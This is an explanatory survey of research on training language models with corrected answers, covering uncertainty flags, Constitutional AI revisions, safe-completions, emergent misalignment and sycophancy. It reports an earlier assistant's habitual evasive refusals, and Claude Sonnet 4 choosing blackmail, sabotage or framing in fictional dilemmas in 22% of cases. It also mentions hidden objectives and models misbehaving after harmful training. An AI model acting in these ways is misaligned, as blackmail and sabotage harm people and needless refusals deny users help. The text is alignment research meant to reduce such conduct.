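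Developers can also keep a doubtful claim and warn the reader about it. Wu, Ni and colleagues compared this with deletion in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025). They estimated how uncertain Llama 3.1 8B was about each claim in a set of human-written answers and selected the most uncertain quarter of the claims. One training set omitted those claims, and another kept the answers intact and listed the uncertain claims at the end.

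Deleting the claims made the trained model's answers more truthful but less helpful. Adding the list had no significant effect on either when the list itself was excluded from the evaluation. The lists were also poor at identifying mistakes. Wu and colleagues scored them by averaging the share of false claims that a model listed and the share of true claims that it left off. Their models scored between 50.5% and 54.7%, where chance would give 50%. Even the best cut-off for their uncertainty measure would have reached only about 62%.

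This is a serious weakness for answers like the one about honey, because the model was confident and wrong. A parent who saw that honey wasn't on the list might trust the advice more.

In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025), the model drafts answers and a larger model finds the mistakes by comparing the drafts with correct answers, so preparing the data doesn't rely on the model's own uncertainty. In biographies, the researchers removed false statements. In medical answers, they cut everything from the first mistake onwards and wrote "Unsure from here". In a variant, they kept the rest of the answer but marked it as uncertain.

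The two versions used the same medical, mathematical and coding prompts, so comparing them shows the effect of the choice of correction. For Llama 3 70B, the statements that the marking variant left unmarked were about as accurate as those in the shortened answers. When marked statements were counted too, its answers were about as complete as after ordinary fine-tuning, so marking kept information that cutting removed. That information is more useful to a programmer who can test a doubtful line of code than to a parent who can't test whether honey is safe.

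The most cautious model, trained on all four subjects, raised the share of correct statements from 51% to 87%. However, it gave only about a quarter of the correct statements needed for a full answer, roughly half as many as a model with ordinary fine-tuning. GPT-5 compared a less cautious version with the original Llama and preferred that version's biographies 66% of the time, but its medical, mathematical and coding answers less than half the time.

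### Revising harmful answers

An answer can be harmful without being false, as when it gives working instructions for a crime. In 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, described how Anthropic had a model correct such answers itself, using a short list of written principles called a constitution. The procedure had four steps:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply.
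2. The model criticizes its answer according to one of 16 principles, picked at random.
3. It rewrites the answer to remove the harmful content.
4. It repeats the critique and revision with newly picked principles, for four revisions in all.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. In its critique, the model calls this an invasion of privacy. The revised answer advises against accessing the neighbour's wifi and warns of legal trouble.

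For supervised fine-tuning, Bai and colleagues paired the original prompt with the revised answers and left out the draft and the critique. They started with a model that had no instruction training and trained it on revisions from all four rounds, covering about 183,000 prompts. To preserve helpfulness, they mixed in ordinary answers to another 135,000 prompts. They then used reinforcement learning, with a language model judging which of two answers was less harmful.

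After each revision, reward models trained on human comparisons scored the answers as more harmless and less helpful. The first revision removed most of the harmful content. Some loss of helpfulness is inevitable on these prompts, because an answer that no longer explains how to break into a neighbour's wifi is less helpful to the user who asked. The scores don't measure how much harmless information the revisions also removed.

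The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the drafts. For the larger models, skipping the critique made almost no difference to the harmlessness score. A revision can therefore be a good training target even when the critique that prompted it is wrong.

#### The problem of evasive answers

Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human comparisons, often answered sensitive questions with replies such as "I can't answer that". After one objectionable question, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues traced this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. Correcting every risky answer by declining would probably produce much the same behavior.

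The constitutional models were almost never evasive and usually explained their objections. However, the researchers had changed the instructions for the people who compared the models, telling them to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. This probably accounts for some of the constitutional models' advantage in the harmlessness ratings. Models trained with too much reinforcement learning added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

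Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI later compared refusals with partial answers more directly in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They argue that teaching a model when to refuse makes it depend too much on how a request sounds. OpenAI's o3 gave full details for igniting a firework material when the question was phrased technically, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

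Their alternative, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, scores an answer by multiplying its helpfulness by its safety, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, which gives 0.09. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, which gives 0.1. A safe overview might score 0.6 and 1, which gives 0.6, so training rewards the model for offering whatever help is safe.

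Yuan and colleagues trained one model with refusal training and another with a new safety training method, keeping everything else the same. Human reviewers rated the models' answers to 2,000 prompts from real users, some harmless and others about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful 30% of the time. An automated grader rated the new method slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity.

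This experiment changed both the reward and the example answers, so it doesn't show what training on edits alone would do. But it suggests that editors should keep the safe part of an answer where they can. Declining to answer the parent would remove the advice about milk and give no warning about honey.

### From corrected cases to wider conduct

Developers often hope that corrections will teach a model good values as well as better answers to particular questions. Researchers can measure only what a model writes or does in a test, so they have to infer its values from that behaviour.

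Harmful medical advice in the training data can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B on 6,849 harmful medical answers mixed with the same number of ordinary chat examples. A language model then judged the trained model's answers to 56 other questions. The table shows the percentage of coherent answers that the judge rated misaligned.

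| Treatment of the selected harmful answers | A quarter selected | Half selected |
|---|---|---|
| Left in the data | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Deleted, along with their prompts | 26.8 | 26.3 |
| Replaced with correct answers | 19.5 | 14.1 |

Replacing a quarter of the harmful answers did more good than deleting half of them. But the deletions removed whole training examples, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an editor cuts one false sentence. It also didn't test replacements that decline to answer, because another language model wrote the replacements with instructions to give real advice rather than refer people elsewhere.

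Some of the benefit came from adding more good medical advice to the data. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the harmful answers and added correct answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1%. Repairing a model after the harmful training gave a similar result. A short round of training on corrections reduced the rate from 28.5% to 2.4%, while correct answers to other medical questions reduced it to 2.5% and ordinary chat examples to only 14.9%.

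These results appear to conflict with Becker and colleagues' finding that training on true facts can teach a model to guess, probably because Qwen had already learned most of the medicine. Before the harmful training, its answers to similar medical questions scored 85.5 out of 100, so the corrections mostly trained it to state what it could already recall.

#### Narrow cases and broader reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied whether good behaviour in one kind of situation carries over to others. The tests put Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases.

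Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well reduced the misbehaviour rate only to 15%. When the example responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. More of this data lowered it to about 1%, but training on similar dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits.

A much smaller dataset worked as well on the dilemmas and better in the audits. In each example, a user faces an ethical problem and Claude gives advice. Claude drafted each response, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Training on the rewritten responses lowered the rate to about 1%. When the final rewrite was left out, the rate was 19%, close to the rate without any of this training.

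The rewriting step makes this study one of the clearest measurements of how much a correction can matter, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test human edits. Claude wrote both the drafts and the revisions, with the relevant principles in its prompt. A user who fixes a wrong dose seldom writes out the reasons, so the study gives no basis for expecting everyday edits to have the same effect. The researchers measured behaviour in dilemmas and audits, so their view that the model learned the underlying principles is an inference, though the improvement in such different situations supports it.

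In one of Epifano's experiments, telling the editor to be honest and avoid harm made almost no difference. The editor, a language model, answered questions about bicycles, pets and home repairs with either that instruction or a neutral one, and the rates of misaligned answers after training differed by only 0.85 points. The instruction may have had so little effect because questions like these give a writer little reason to discuss ethics.

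#### Admitting mistakes and resisting false claims

Honesty about mistakes may also carry over to other situations. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that models trained to admit their errors became more honest in very different ones, including about hidden objectives. The researchers gave the models these objectives in a prompt and caution that the result may not hold for objectives a model learns in training.

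Ordinary edits don't teach a model to admit errors. In the honey example, the corrected answer contains no admission that an earlier version was wrong. To teach this, a developer could keep the false answer in the conversation, add a reply that corrects it, and train only on the reply.

Corrections can also make a model too quick to disagree with users. Suppose the parent had written, "My mother says honey is fine at this age," and the model had agreed. The corrected answer has to disagree. If the data contain many corrections like this and few cases where the user is right, the model might learn to contradict people instead of checking what they say.

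Some evidence supports this concern, though not from training on edits. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes removing some of a model's weights to stop it from giving in to users' false claims. The improvement extended to new questions and other kinds of pressure, but the model also became less willing to change its answer in response to credible sources.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tests whether models accept a user's suggestion when the user is right. The researchers took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and added a user's suggestion of the right answer. Three models trained with their method accepted the suggestion between 65% and 80% of the time. A developer who trains on corrections could run the same test before and after training. If the acceptance rate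 falls, the developer could add training examples in which the user is right.
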